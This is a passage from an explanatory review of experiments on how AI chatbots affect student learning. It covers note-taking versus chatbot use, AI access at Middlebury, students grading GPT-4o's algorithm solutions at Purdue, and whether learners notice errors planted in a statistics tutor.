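Taking notes beat using the chatbot by about 0.4 SD on both facts and comprehension. Combining the two beat the chatbot alone by only about 0.14 SD, which was barely statistically significant, and made no difference to free recall. These comparisons are between the same student's scores on two passages, so differences in ability between students can't explain them.

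It is harder to say whether notes alone are better than notes with a chatbot, because no student did both. Notes alone had a clearly larger advantage over the chatbot alone than notes with the chatbot did, but Kreijkes and colleagues advise caution about this indirect comparison.

The combination may have done less well partly because students copied from the chatbot. For about a quarter of them, more than 70 percent of the three-word sequences in their notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies, and for 16 percent of students, more than 90 percent did. Their notes were about as long as those of students without a chatbot, roughly 100 words, so a teacher glancing at them might not have noticed. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest blocking pasting, or having students talk to the chatbot first and take notes afterwards without it.

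### What the students asked

The students sent 4,929 messages, usually around ten per passage when they had only the chatbot. Nearly half asked for background or a fuller explanation, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. About 15 percent asked for a summary or the key points, and 12 percent asked for help understanding the text, mostly the meaning of a word. Around 10 percent were off-topic.

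Most of these questions were sensible, but the students still did worse with the chatbot. Very few messages made them retrieve or check anything. Students asked for study help, such as a quiz or a memory aid, in only 39 messages, checked their own understanding in 26, and questioned in six whether the chatbot could be trusted. They used the chatbot to get information, much as Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders used the passage.

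Kreijkes and colleagues also suggest that students who asked for Mandela's life story or why America feared communism may have learned things the test didn't cover, since every question was about the passage. That could account for some of the gap, although a teacher who set the passage would presumably want students to remember it.

Students enjoyed the chatbot more than note-taking, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and rated it easier and more helpful for learning the text. They thought they had done equally well with both. Of the students, 42 percent preferred the chatbot and 27 percent preferred notes. Those who chose notes often said they valued doing the work themselves. Among the few who preferred the chatbot alone to the chatbot with notes, the most common reason was that it did the work for them.

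The experiment had no group that only read the passages, so the chatbot may still be better than reading alone. Kreijkes and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would have been useful, but they couldn't recruit enough students for it. The students were also more used to taking notes than to using chatbots. About half took notes often or always when studying, while about 15 percent used chatbots that often.

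### Thirty-five minutes to learn a topic and write about it

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, in spring 2025. The 211 undergraduates each got one of three topics they knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words, starting from a short introductory text. Contractor and Reyes randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open in a browser tab, and about 70 percent of them used it. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website, but not AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, again without help, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay on the same topic. They hadn't known about these later tasks, and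 almost nobody had looked anything up in between.

| Unaided test | AI forbidden | Gain from being allowed AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after studying | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 SD |
| A week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 SD |

In both cases the gain is a little under half a question per student. The later gain is suggestive evidence of a lasting benefit, with a p-value of 0.068. If AI access made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. The gain in percentage points roughly halved over the week, but the test was too small to show whether the benefit faded. There was no sign of the reversal that Roediger and Karpicke saw after a week.

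The essay results were similar. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but a detector also flagged far more of their text as AI-written, so that difference reflects assisted performance. A week later, when the same students wrote without AI, their essays were about 0.24 SD better, a gain that was also only marginally significant.

Some of the immediate gain came from cheating on the test. Supervisors caught about 3 percent of the students without AI access using forbidden resources, and about 8 or 9 percent of those with it. When asked a week later, about 1 percent of the students without access and 11 percent of those with it admitted cheating. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains roughly a fifth of the gain. Leaving out everyone who admitted cheating cuts the gain to 0.15 SD, while leaving out those the supervisors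 caught cuts it only to 0.24 SD. Nobody was caught cheating or admitted to it on the test a week later, so the gain on that test, though smaller and less certain, is less affected by cheating.

### What the Middlebury students thought they knew

Students who were allowed to use AI didn't feel they knew more than those who weren't. Both groups rated their knowledge a little under 5 out of 10 after studying and about 4 a week later, with no significant difference either time. The Turkish result was different, since students with the plain chatbot learned less without noticing. In both studies, though, students' ratings poorly reflected a real difference between the groups.

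These students weren't overconfident either. After the second test, both groups guessed that they had got about 37 or 38 percent right, when the average was 51 percent. They may not have counted lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions. Klopukh's students overestimated their scores, but they made their predictions before taking the test.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how they would have scored in the other group. Students who had been denied AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25 points. Those who had been allowed it thought it had raised theirs by 3, close to the actual gain of 4. Using AI on this task seems to have made students' estimates more realistic. Most of them already used it for their studies, so general familiarity had not been enough.

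### A model of tutoring and delegation

Both groups spent about the same time studying, but students with AI spent a smaller share of it writing (down 5.3 percentage points from 53 percent) and a larger share reading and searching (up 4.4 points from 44 percent). In a session of about 34 minutes, that shift is less than two minutes, which seems too small to explain the whole gain. Students probably also learned more from each minute of reading.

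Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model to explain how this could happen. A student divides her effort between research, *r*, and writing, *w*. Both add to her knowledge, *K*, and writing also produces the essay, whose quality is *Q*:

*K* = *a* × *r* + *b* × *w*

*Q* = *w* + *c* × *K*

Here *a* and *b* are how much she learns from a unit of each kind of effort, and *c* is how much of her knowledge shows in the essay. She cares about both knowledge and the essay, and each extra unit of effort is harder for her than the last, so she eventually stops.

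AI enters the model in two ways. As a tutor, it raises *a* because the student can ask about whatever confuses her, and she reads more because reading is now more useful. She can also have AI write the essay. The essay's quality then no longer depends on what she does, so she has less reason to read or write.

To illustrate their model, Contractor and Reyes set all its quantities to 1. Without AI, Hanna would put 2 units of effort into research and 3 into writing, and gain 5 units of knowledge. Now suppose a chatbot makes her reading 50 percent more productive. If she still writes the essay herself, she puts 3 units of effort into each task and gains 7.5 units of knowledge. If the chatbot writes it, she puts only 1.5 units into research and 1 into writing, such as taking a few notes, and gains 3.25. To delegate the essay and still know as much as she would have without AI, she would need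 a chatbot that doubled what she learns from reading. These numbers are made up, but they show how the same tool could help one student and harm another.

The model also predicts that students delegate more when the AI's essay is good, when they have other things to do with the time, and when they care less about learning. A student may even hand in an AI essay that is worse than the one she would have written, because it saves her the effort. At Middlebury, students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for their essays, which gave them a reason to learn the material. Students usually earn homework marks only for what they hand in, so the model would predict more delegation on homework.

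However, Contractor and Reyes built the model to fit results they already had, so the fit is not independent evidence. The model also assumes that tutoring never reduces what a student learns from a unit of research, so AI can harm her learning only by writing for her. Schworm and Renkl's experiment suggests that explanations can harm learning too, because the written explanations there replaced some of the students' own.

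### Who asked for explanations and who asked for an essay

The model also implies that students who delegate should lose their advantage once the AI is gone, while students who use it as a tutor should keep what they learned. To check this, a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. The table shows how far each group was above or below the students without AI access, in standard deviations.

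| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Test straight after | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a helper, mainly for explanations | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work for them | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The pattern fits the prediction, especially for the essays. Students who had ChatGPT do the work wrote much better essays with it, but not once they had to write without it. However, there were only seven of these students, and none of the differences on the later test was significant at the 5 percent level.

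The students also chose how to use the chatbot, and the groups differed from the start. Those seven had answered 43 percent of the questions correctly before studying, against 27 percent for the students who mainly wanted explanations. The grouping is also uncertain. When an AI model labelled the same conversations, it put 18 students in the bottom row instead of 7. In the July 2026 version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, that group made up 32 percent of AI users, and by October it was 9 percent. I would treat the table as a description of what these students did, and as weak evidence that asking for explanations helped them.

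Students who handed over part of the writing and also asked questions about the topic gained as much as anyone. If that held up in a larger sample, it would mean that handing over part of the writing does little harm to a student who also asks questions.

### How both trials could be right

Contractor and Reyes point out that Kreijkes and colleagues compared the chatbot with another learning activity, while they themselves compared AI access with studying as usual. In the English schools, the chatbot replaced note-taking, so students who had only the chatbot didn't have to write anything except their questions. At Middlebury, ChatGPT was added to a task in which everyone had to write an essay, and students with access still spent nearly half their time writing. Given the generation effect, one would expect a loss in the English schools and a much smaller one, if any, at Middlebury.

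This doesn't explain everything, because the English students who took notes with a chatbot were also producing something, yet they seem to have gained less than those who only took notes. Copying probably explains part of the difference, and the material may explain more. Everything on the English students' test was in a 385-word passage. The Middlebury text was technical, written at university level and more than three times as long, so there was more to confuse students and more for a good explanation to add. Some of the English students said they didn't know what to ask, and Kreijkes and colleagues think a chatbot might help more with texts that students struggle to read.

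Contractor and Reyes also note that the English students could choose how long to study, so their results might partly reflect time saved. That is unlikely to matter much, because students spent less than a minute longer on notes than on the chatbot, and time on the task didn't predict their scores.

The fixed study time makes the Middlebury result harder to apply outside the laboratory. Students there could finish early but couldn't leave, and most used the full 35 minutes. At home, a student could use the time saved for something else. The Chinese students in Strömberg and colleagues' data finished their homework faster with AI, and their exam scores fell. Contractor and Reyes say their results don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

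The trials also differed in the students' age, the model they used and whether they expected a test. Any of these could have affected the results, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

### Two weeks and six weeks later

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, let study time vary and tested students much later. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked, and he told the others not to use AI. Forty-five days later, he gave them a surprise test with 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent right and the other group 68.5 percent, a gap of 0.68 SD.

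The ChatGPT group also studied for much less time, 3.2 hours against 5.8 by their own account. After adjusting for this, Barcaui found that the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65 but was still significant, and he concludes that shorter study time doesn't fully explain the harm from ChatGPT. The adjustment is shaky because, going by the reported averages and spreads, few students in one group studied for as long as students in the other, so it relies on assumptions about how the groups would have compared at equal study times. The shorter study time probably explains a good part of the gap, but it is hard to say how much.

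Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. About equally many dropped out of each group, but the ones who stayed may have differed in other ways. Barcaui didn't check whether the students told to avoid AI really did. If some of them used it anyway, the true effect could be larger than the one he found. Each student prepared only one topic but was tested on the whole set, so some questions may have covered things a student had only heard in a classmate's presentation. The paper includes curves showing the ChatGPT group forgetting faster, but they assume that both groups started at 100 percent. There was no test straight after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group could equally have learned less in the first place.

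The effect may also depend on what students are learning to do. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two small randomised experiments at Komazawa University in Tokyo, in which some students could use Google's chatbot during a learning activity and all of them did a similar task without it two weeks later. In the first, 50 students wrote essays. Those who had used the chatbot scored about the same on the later essay as the others (6.50 versus 6.23), but with so few students, the experiment couldn't rule out a loss or gain of about a point.

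In the second experiment, 65 students learned to write references, the entries in a list of sources. The chatbot group scored 5.98 and the others 7.54, a difference of 1.3 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 10th. The paper's explanation is that references follow strict rules that are tedious to apply, so students were more tempted to let the chatbot apply them. An essay on a familiar kind of question also draws on writing skills that students have built up over years, which one session with a chatbot is unlikely to change much. A student who has never formatted a reference by hand has no comparable skills to draw on.

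## Grading the AI's solutions in an algorithms course at Purdue

In the Brazilian and Japanese experiments, students used a chatbot to help them produce something. A teacher can instead let the chatbot do the explaining and ask students to critique its answer. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) compared this kind of critique with ordinary problem solving over a whole semester at Purdue University in Indiana. It is the most direct test so far of replacing solving with critique.

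### Learning from somebody else's mistakes

Long before chatbots, researchers gave students *erroneous examples*, which are worked examples with a mistake in them. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes one common explanation of why these might teach more than correct ones. A mistake is more likely to get a learner stuck, and she then has to reflect on what she knows and repair it. If Hanna reads that the chance of drawing two red marbles is 3/5 × 3/5 and her teacher says this is wrong, she has to work out why.

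Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning*, had 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students study examples about the size of decimals. A child may think that 0.25 is bigger than 0.7 because 25 is bigger than 7. Some students compared a correct example with an incorrect one, while others compared two correct ones. The students who saw incorrect examples learned the correct procedures and remembered key concepts better, and they mentioned correct concepts more often in their explanations. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published a journal article on the comparison in 2012.

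Booth, Lange and colleagues (2013), in *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra*, ran two experiments in algebra classes. In the first, students who explained worked examples while practising with a Cognitive Tutor understood the concepts better than students who only practised. In the second, incorrect examples, alone or alongside correct ones, seemed especially good for conceptual understanding.

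*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment closest to a critique task. Some of the 208 middle-school students had to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors with decimals, while the rest solved equivalent problems and got feedback. The groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the students who had corrected errors were 0.62 SD ahead, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 73rd. They were also better at judging which of their own answers were right, although they liked the materials less.

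Later results are weaker. Durkin's *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), a larger experiment with 342 students, found no overall advantage for incorrect examples, and about 36 percent of students were still highly confident in their errors afterwards. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, by Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, also found no benefit when undergraduates practised fractions. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, by Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), pooled 42 papers and found an average advantage of 0.136 SD over correct examples or problem solving, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Students gained more when they had to explain the error or read an explanation of it than when they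 got no explanation.

In many of these studies, students knew the example was wrong, which Julie Booth thinks is essential. She told Education Week in *Want to Boost Math Learning?* (Sparks, 2023) that asking students to judge whether a solution is correct "doesn't work", because struggling students often look at a wrong one and think they would have done the same. A chatbot's solution isn't labelled correct or incorrect, so students who critique it usually have to make the judgement that Booth says struggling students can't make.

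In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students thought aloud while looking for errors. Most high-ability students tried to write their own solution first, while most average students went straight to the given solution and were easily influenced by it. A strong student who grades a solution may therefore do much of the work of solving the problem.

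### Solving or grading for half a semester

Dickey and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2025 in a third-year course on algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computer programs follow. Students design algorithms, prove that they always give the right answer, and work out how long they take to run.

Each of the six homework assignments had four exercises, and the first three were the same for everyone. On the fourth, which was much harder, one group solved the problem while the other gave it to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and graded its solution. The groups swapped roles after the midterm. The researchers asked students whom they usually worked with and randomised these working groups instead of individuals, so that friends would get the same version. The analysis covers 220 students.

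Students had to say whether the algorithm and its proof worked, point to any mistake, and argue whether it was minor, like a calculation error, or major, like a missing step. They did not have to supply a correct solution. Dickey and colleagues had tried each problem in several ChatGPT sessions and chosen ones that GPT-4o consistently got wrong. They didn't tell students this, but after a homework or two students may have guessed that the solutions always contained a mistake.

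### A roller coaster made of spare parts

One of the hard exercises was to write a program that builds the longest possible amusement park ride out of spare parts. Each part is a string of plus and minus signs, where a plus is a one-foot climb and a minus is a one-foot drop. The ride can use any of the parts in any order, but it has to start and end on the ground and never go below it. Its length is the number of signs.

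Suppose the parts are `--+++`, `--++`, `++`, `+` and `---`, and a program goes through them in this order, deciding whether to add each one to the end of the ride. It can't use the first two, because both begin with a drop and the ride is still on the ground. The best it can do is `++`, `+`, `---`, which has length 6.

A different order gives a much longer ride. Starting with `++` takes the ride two feet up, high enough for `--++` to dip to the ground and come back. Then `--+++` dips to the ground again and ends at three feet, and `---` brings the ride down. This ride has length 14, which is the longest possible because the only longer one would use all five parts and end a foot above the ground.

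The program therefore has to sort the parts before choosing among them. Dickey and colleagues sort them by the lowest point each would reach on its own. The program then fills in a table, a technique called dynamic programming. In the table below, each row makes one more part available, and each column is a height at which the ride could end. Each entry gives the length of the longest ride that ends at that height.

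| Part added to the choice | Ground | 1 ft | 2 ft | 3 ft | 4 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `++` | 0 | – | 2 | – | – |
| `+` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| `--++` | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | – |
| `--+++` | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| `---` | 14 | 15 | 6 | 11 | 12 |

The 11 in the fourth row, for example, comes from adding the five signs of `--+++` to the ride of length 6 that ended at two feet. The answer is the 14 in the bottom row under "Ground".

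GPT-4o's solutions left out the sorting, and many also used a one-dimensional table where the problem needs two dimensions. The missing sort is easy to overlook because every ride the unsorted program considers is legal, so a student who checks the solution line by line may find no false statement. To expose the error, she has to ask which rides the program never considers, and ideally find a set of parts like this one, where the order matters.

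Finding the right repair is harder still. Sorting by lowest point works for these five parts but not for every set. Given `++++`, `---+` and `--`, it puts `--` before `---+`, which would take the ride below ground. The opposite order uses all three parts and avoids this. A complete rule sorts by lowest point only the parts that end at least as high as they started. The others go last, ordered by how far they climb back up from their lowest point, with the largest climb first. A student who wrote only "it should have sorted the parts" would have found the error without knowing how to fix it.

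### Exams and homework

Each exam included a question that needed the same main idea as one of the hard exercises. On the midterm, students had to schedule as many trading strategies as possible without letting the total profit grow too fast. Like the exercise, this requires sorting first and then filling in a table. The table in this section compares students who had graded GPT-4o's solutions in the weeks before each exam with students who had solved the problems.

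| Average score | Had been grading | Had been solving |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm (out of 101) | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Matched midterm question (out of 15) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Final exam (out of 113) | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Matched final question (out of 15) | 5.4 | 5.8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On the midterm, the effect size was −0.08 SD, and the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 4.8 points lower for the graders to 2.6 points higher. On the final, Dickey and colleagues report an effect size of −0.05 SD, with an interval from −5.4 to 3.6 points. The groups had swapped roles by then, but they subtracted the same group's score both times, so the minus sign on the final means that the students who had been grading more recently did slightly better.

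The final is less informative than the midterm because by then every student had graded three solutions and solved three problems, so the breakdown by topic is more useful than the overall score. On questions about the first half of the course, students who had graded solutions on those topics scored 71 percent and students who had solved the problems scored 73 percent. On questions about the second half, both groups scored 46 percent.

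The matched questions should be the most sensitive measure, but the one on the midterm was too hard. At least half of the students in each group scored zero on it. This *floor effect* leaves little room for a difference to appear, and Dickey and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. The matched question on the final worked better and showed no reliable difference between the groups.

The homework scores looked quite different.

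| Average score on the hard exercise (out of 10) | Graded GPT-4o's solution | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Divide and conquer | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Dynamic programming | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Graph problems | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Network flow | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Reductions | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Both groups scored higher on the hard exercises when they were grading, by 18 percentage points in one group and 9 in the other. This doesn't show that they learned more, because solvers needed a correct algorithm, a proof and a running time for full marks, while graders needed an accurate diagnosis of the AI's solution. On the graph exercise, graders scored more than twice as high as solvers, but they did no better on the matched question in the final, which used the same trick of making several copies of the graph and connecting them.

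An hour before the midterm, students rated how comfortable and confident they felt about each topic, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Adams and colleagues had found that finding and correcting errors helped students judge their own answers. This experiment does not show whether critique improves calibration, because the survey was anonymous and the researchers couldn't match students' confidence to their scores.

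After the final, students gave grading a neutral rating for how much it had helped them learn compared with solving the problem. About 77 percent said the assignments had not changed how they studied. Those who had changed their habits found grading more helpful, but they may simply have taken the exercise more seriously.

### How large a difference could have gone unnoticed

Dickey and colleagues warn that finding no significant difference does not prove that grading and solving are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers would choose in advance a difference too small to matter, then check that every plausible effect is smaller than that. Suppose a loss of 0.2 SD matters, which is about the size of the exam loss among the Turkish students with GPT Base. On the Purdue midterm, that is a little under three points. The plausible effects range from a loss of almost five points to a slight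 gain, so grading could have lowered scores as much as GPT Base did without the experiment detecting it.

The true range is probably wider, because Dickey and colleagues randomised working groups but, unlike Bastani and colleagues with their Turkish classes, analysed the students as if they had been randomised individually. Dickey and colleagues argue that accounting for the groups would, if anything, reinforce their null results. It would make the differences even less statistically significant, but it would also widen the ranges, making it harder to rule out a real loss or gain.

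The experiment also changed only a small part of the course. The hard exercise was one of four and counted for 10 of the 100 points, and students had done only three hard exercises before the midterm. Even if grading taught much less than solving, the effect on the whole exam would be small. No group skipped the hard exercises, so it is also possible that neither solving nor grading them taught students much that the other exercises didn't.

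The result still counts against two stronger claims. If students learned far more by criticising AI solutions than by solving problems, the matched question on the final should have shown some sign of it. And the collapse in exam scores that one might fear from the generation effect didn't happen when grading replaced some hard problems. But students kept solving three ordinary exercises in every homework, so the experiment provides little evidence about a course that replaced most of its problem solving with critique.

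The task also differed from the ones that worked best with schoolchildren, because Adams and colleagues' students had to correct the errors, which reflected misconceptions common among children their age. GPT-4o's errors weren't selected in this way and may not be mistakes that the students would have made themselves. Dickey and colleagues suggest asking students to identify the first invalid step, construct a case where the algorithm fails, and then propose and explain a correction. University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary of a 2025 review for lecturers, similarly recommends prompts such as "How would you fix it?" but warns against overwhelming beginners. Repairing the roller-coaster program takes nearly as much work as writing it, so a critique task with a repair step is partly a problem-solving task.

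### What students say when they judge AI output

Critique tasks ask students to justify their verdicts, so the kind of reasons they give matters. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, studied 44 students at two American universities who used a chatbot for a course project. The chatbot prompted students to accept or adapt its suggestions and write down why, but did not offer rejection as an option.

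Students who adapted AI suggestions did not score significantly higher than those who accepted them (1.61 versus 1.44) on a scale of how critically people evaluate AI responses. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Some students who accepted a suggestion gave a sensible reason, and some who adapted one kept most of it and changed only what didn't fit their audience. Lee and Yu conclude that students' reasoning is a better indicator of critical use than their choice to accept or adapt.

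Lee and Yu sorted the students' reasons into eight criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the task, fit with the audience, practicality, creativity, fairness and ethics. Students wrote that suggestions were "too generic" or "not realistic". Most of these criteria concern whether a suggestion is useful for the project, which a student can often judge without knowing whether it is true. Even the accuracy category includes the comment "It explained the concept well", which a student could just as easily write about a fluent but wrong explanation. Lee and Yu did not check whether the students' judgements were correct or whether making them taught the students anything.

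Bernstein and Sibia (2026), in *Flawed but Memorable*, looked more closely at what students need to know to find a flaw. They gave ten University of Toronto students AI explanations of two programming ideas the students had already studied: linked lists, in which each item stores the location of only the next one, and recursion, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it. For each idea, students read a plain technical explanation and an analogy based on one of their interests, and thought aloud as they criticised both.

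Analogies are a useful test because chatbots rely on them more than students do. In *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that students asked to explain a graph to second graders seldom used an analogy unprompted, but AI explanations of the same graph did use analogies. To check an analogy, a student has to know both the concept and the thing it is compared to.

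One of Bernstein and Sibia's students, a fan of the manga *One Piece*, read that a linked list is like the series' voyage from island to island. The student objected that the route eventually returns to the first island, which makes it a different kind of list. The student also rejected a comparison between recursion and a badminton rally, because a rally doesn't get closer to ending with each shot, and proposed golf instead. Someone who understood linked lists but didn't know the series could have missed the first flaw.

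Familiarity did not always make students more critical. One said they were "less critical about it because I could trust it more" when they knew an analogy was made for them, while another trusted the personalised versions less. The study had ten students and no test of learning, so it cannot show how common either reaction is or whether criticising an analogy improves understanding of the concept. The students also already knew the concepts, unlike a student who asks a chatbot about something new.

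### When the model stops making mistakes

The Purdue assignments depended on GPT-4o getting the problems wrong. Current models can solve most exercises at this level, including ones like the roller coaster. If students gave them the same prompt today, many would get a correct algorithm with a correct proof. A student could then write "the solution works" and be right without having understood it. Students who checked it carefully would be studying a worked example, which can be useful, but they would no longer be learning from an error.

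Teachers could look for problems that defeat the newer models, but these would often be too hard for students too. They could also keep using an old model, or give everyone the same solution with a deliberate mistake. Dickey and colleagues also suggest considering a common solution, because their students each graded a slightly different one. A teacher who picks the mistake can base it on a misconception that students have, as Adams and colleagues did, and can include some correct solutions so that students can't assume there is always an error. But students would then get less practice at judging the AI they use, whose mistakes are rarer and probably harder to spot.

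Stronger models also make it easier for students to outsource the critique. A student can paste GPT-4o's roller-coaster solution into a newer chatbot, ask what is wrong with it, and probably get a good diagnosis and a set of parts that demonstrates the error. A take-home critique is therefore no safer from copying than an ordinary exercise. Having students write their critiques in class without AI would avoid this and show whether they can find an error on their own.

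Critiquing AI output remains useful when the output can be mostly correct and still misleading. Bernstein and Sibia generated their analogies with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both far more capable than GPT-4o, and didn't plant any mistakes. They chose versions that covered the material and read clearly, but didn't require the comparisons to be accurate in every detail. Students still found flaws, mostly where they knew the subject of the comparison well.

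## Whether learners notice errors planted in a statistics chatbot

The Purdue students knew to look for mistakes because they had to decide whether a solution worked, and the Toronto students criticised explanations of ideas they had already studied. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new topic usually has neither advantage. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such learners notice when the chatbot is wrong.

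### A faulty chatbot with a report button

Li and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in an online course much like those on Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were learning. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as much as they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for reporting them.

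Even so, learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60 to 66 percent of the same problems right.

Some people may have spotted an error without clicking the button, but probably not many, because accuracy fell by half. Learners had the chatbot's help during practice, so the gap in practice scores partly reflects people copying a wrong idea into an answer, and it doesn't show how long they believed it. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered *self-efficacy*, people's belief that they can succeed at something. Learners may have blamed themselves for wrong answers that came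 from the chatbot.

The study was quasi-experimental, so random assignment did not fully determine which learners encountered which errors. Li and colleagues estimated the errors' effects with a statistical model, and the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. People who ask a chatbot about a topic may find that topic harder than people who don't, which could make the errors look more harmful than they were. But a hidden difference between learners would have to be large to explain the whole gap of roughly 35 points.

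### How the learners checked

In interviews, some participants said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them.

The first rule fails for beginners. Suppose Hanna reads that a trial of a new drug had a p-value below 0.05, and a chatbot tells her this means there is less than a 5 percent chance that the drug is useless. This is a common mistake, because the p-value is only the chance that a useless drug would do at least this well in the trial. If researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 900 are useless, about 45 useless ones will pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. If 80 of the 100 working drugs also pass, then 45 of the 125 drugs that pass, or 36 percent, are useless.

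Hanna has no beliefs about p-values that the chatbot's reply could contradict, so she feels no need to check it. If she opens the textbook anyway, she will find something like "the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug has no effect". To a beginner, that can look like a longer version of the chatbot's answer.

Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell furthest among people who knew less about the subject and among women. With 177 participants, the subgroup differences are less certain than the overall result, and they don't show why women's scores fell further.

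### A shorter answer and a less certain one

The same group then tested two changes meant to make errors easier to notice, again in a quasi-experimental setting (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*). One chatbot gave shorter answers, and the other always expressed uncertainty.

Shorter answers helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. They may have helped because a fallacy, unlike a false definition, is visible in the text itself. Readers can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the previous sentence without knowing much statistics, and this is easier in a short answer.

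People were less likely to adopt wrong answers from the chatbot that signaled uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues concluded that the signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need some other way to stay engaged.

A chatbot that hedges every reply gives no information about which replies to check. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, a hedged reply still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it instead hedged 80 percent of its wrong answers and only 10 percent of its right ones, about 47 percent of its hedged replies would be wrong, and those replies would be well worth checking. But that requires a chatbot that can detect its own errors fairly well.

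Standing warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" have the same weakness. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising systems of equations (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2026). A cartoon fox called Maddox gave the students hints, all correct. Some students were told that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance, while the others were told only to read his messages carefully.

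The warned students asked for more hints, 1.09 per step against 0.75, a difference of about a third of an SD. They made about as many errors and took about as long as the other students. They may have been checking one hint against another, or they may have felt less sure of themselves and relied on Maddox more. Nagashima and colleagues couldn't tell whether the warning affected learning, because class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test. The experiment also doesn't show whether warned students would have caught a real mistake, because there were none.

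### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

The trial *When LLMs Hallucinate* seems to contradict the statistics study. Learners whose mathematics feedback was always wrong improved significantly between the pretest and the posttest and gained more than learners who got no feedback, as did learners whose feedback was always right. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not gain significantly more than those who got none.

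The researchers' explanation is that people noticed the errors and thought harder. Those with entirely wrong feedback spent longer on the problems and were more confused than those with none, and learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. The explanation is plausible for school mathematics, where people can often test an answer. If Hanna solves 2*x* + 3 = 11, gets 4, and reads that the answer is 7, she can put 7 into the equation, get 17, and conclude that the feedback is wrong. After a few such cases she would stop trusting it and rely on her own working. Feedback that is wrong half the time is harder to deal with, because she can't simply trust or ignore it.

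Some results fit less well with the idea that noticing errors helped people learn. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, so if that idea were true, they should also have gained more from it. There was no sign that they did, although a trial with about 63 people per group could easily have missed this. The extra time may have mattered more than noticing errors. One group did significantly better than the no-feedback group and another did not, but this is weak evidence that those two groups differed from each other.

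The trial also did not measure transfer, because the pretest and posttest used identical questions, and it left long-term effects to future research. It does support the claim that wrong feedback can be better than none when learners can tell it is wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that people still learned something from explanations with arithmetic slips, which is consistent with this claim.

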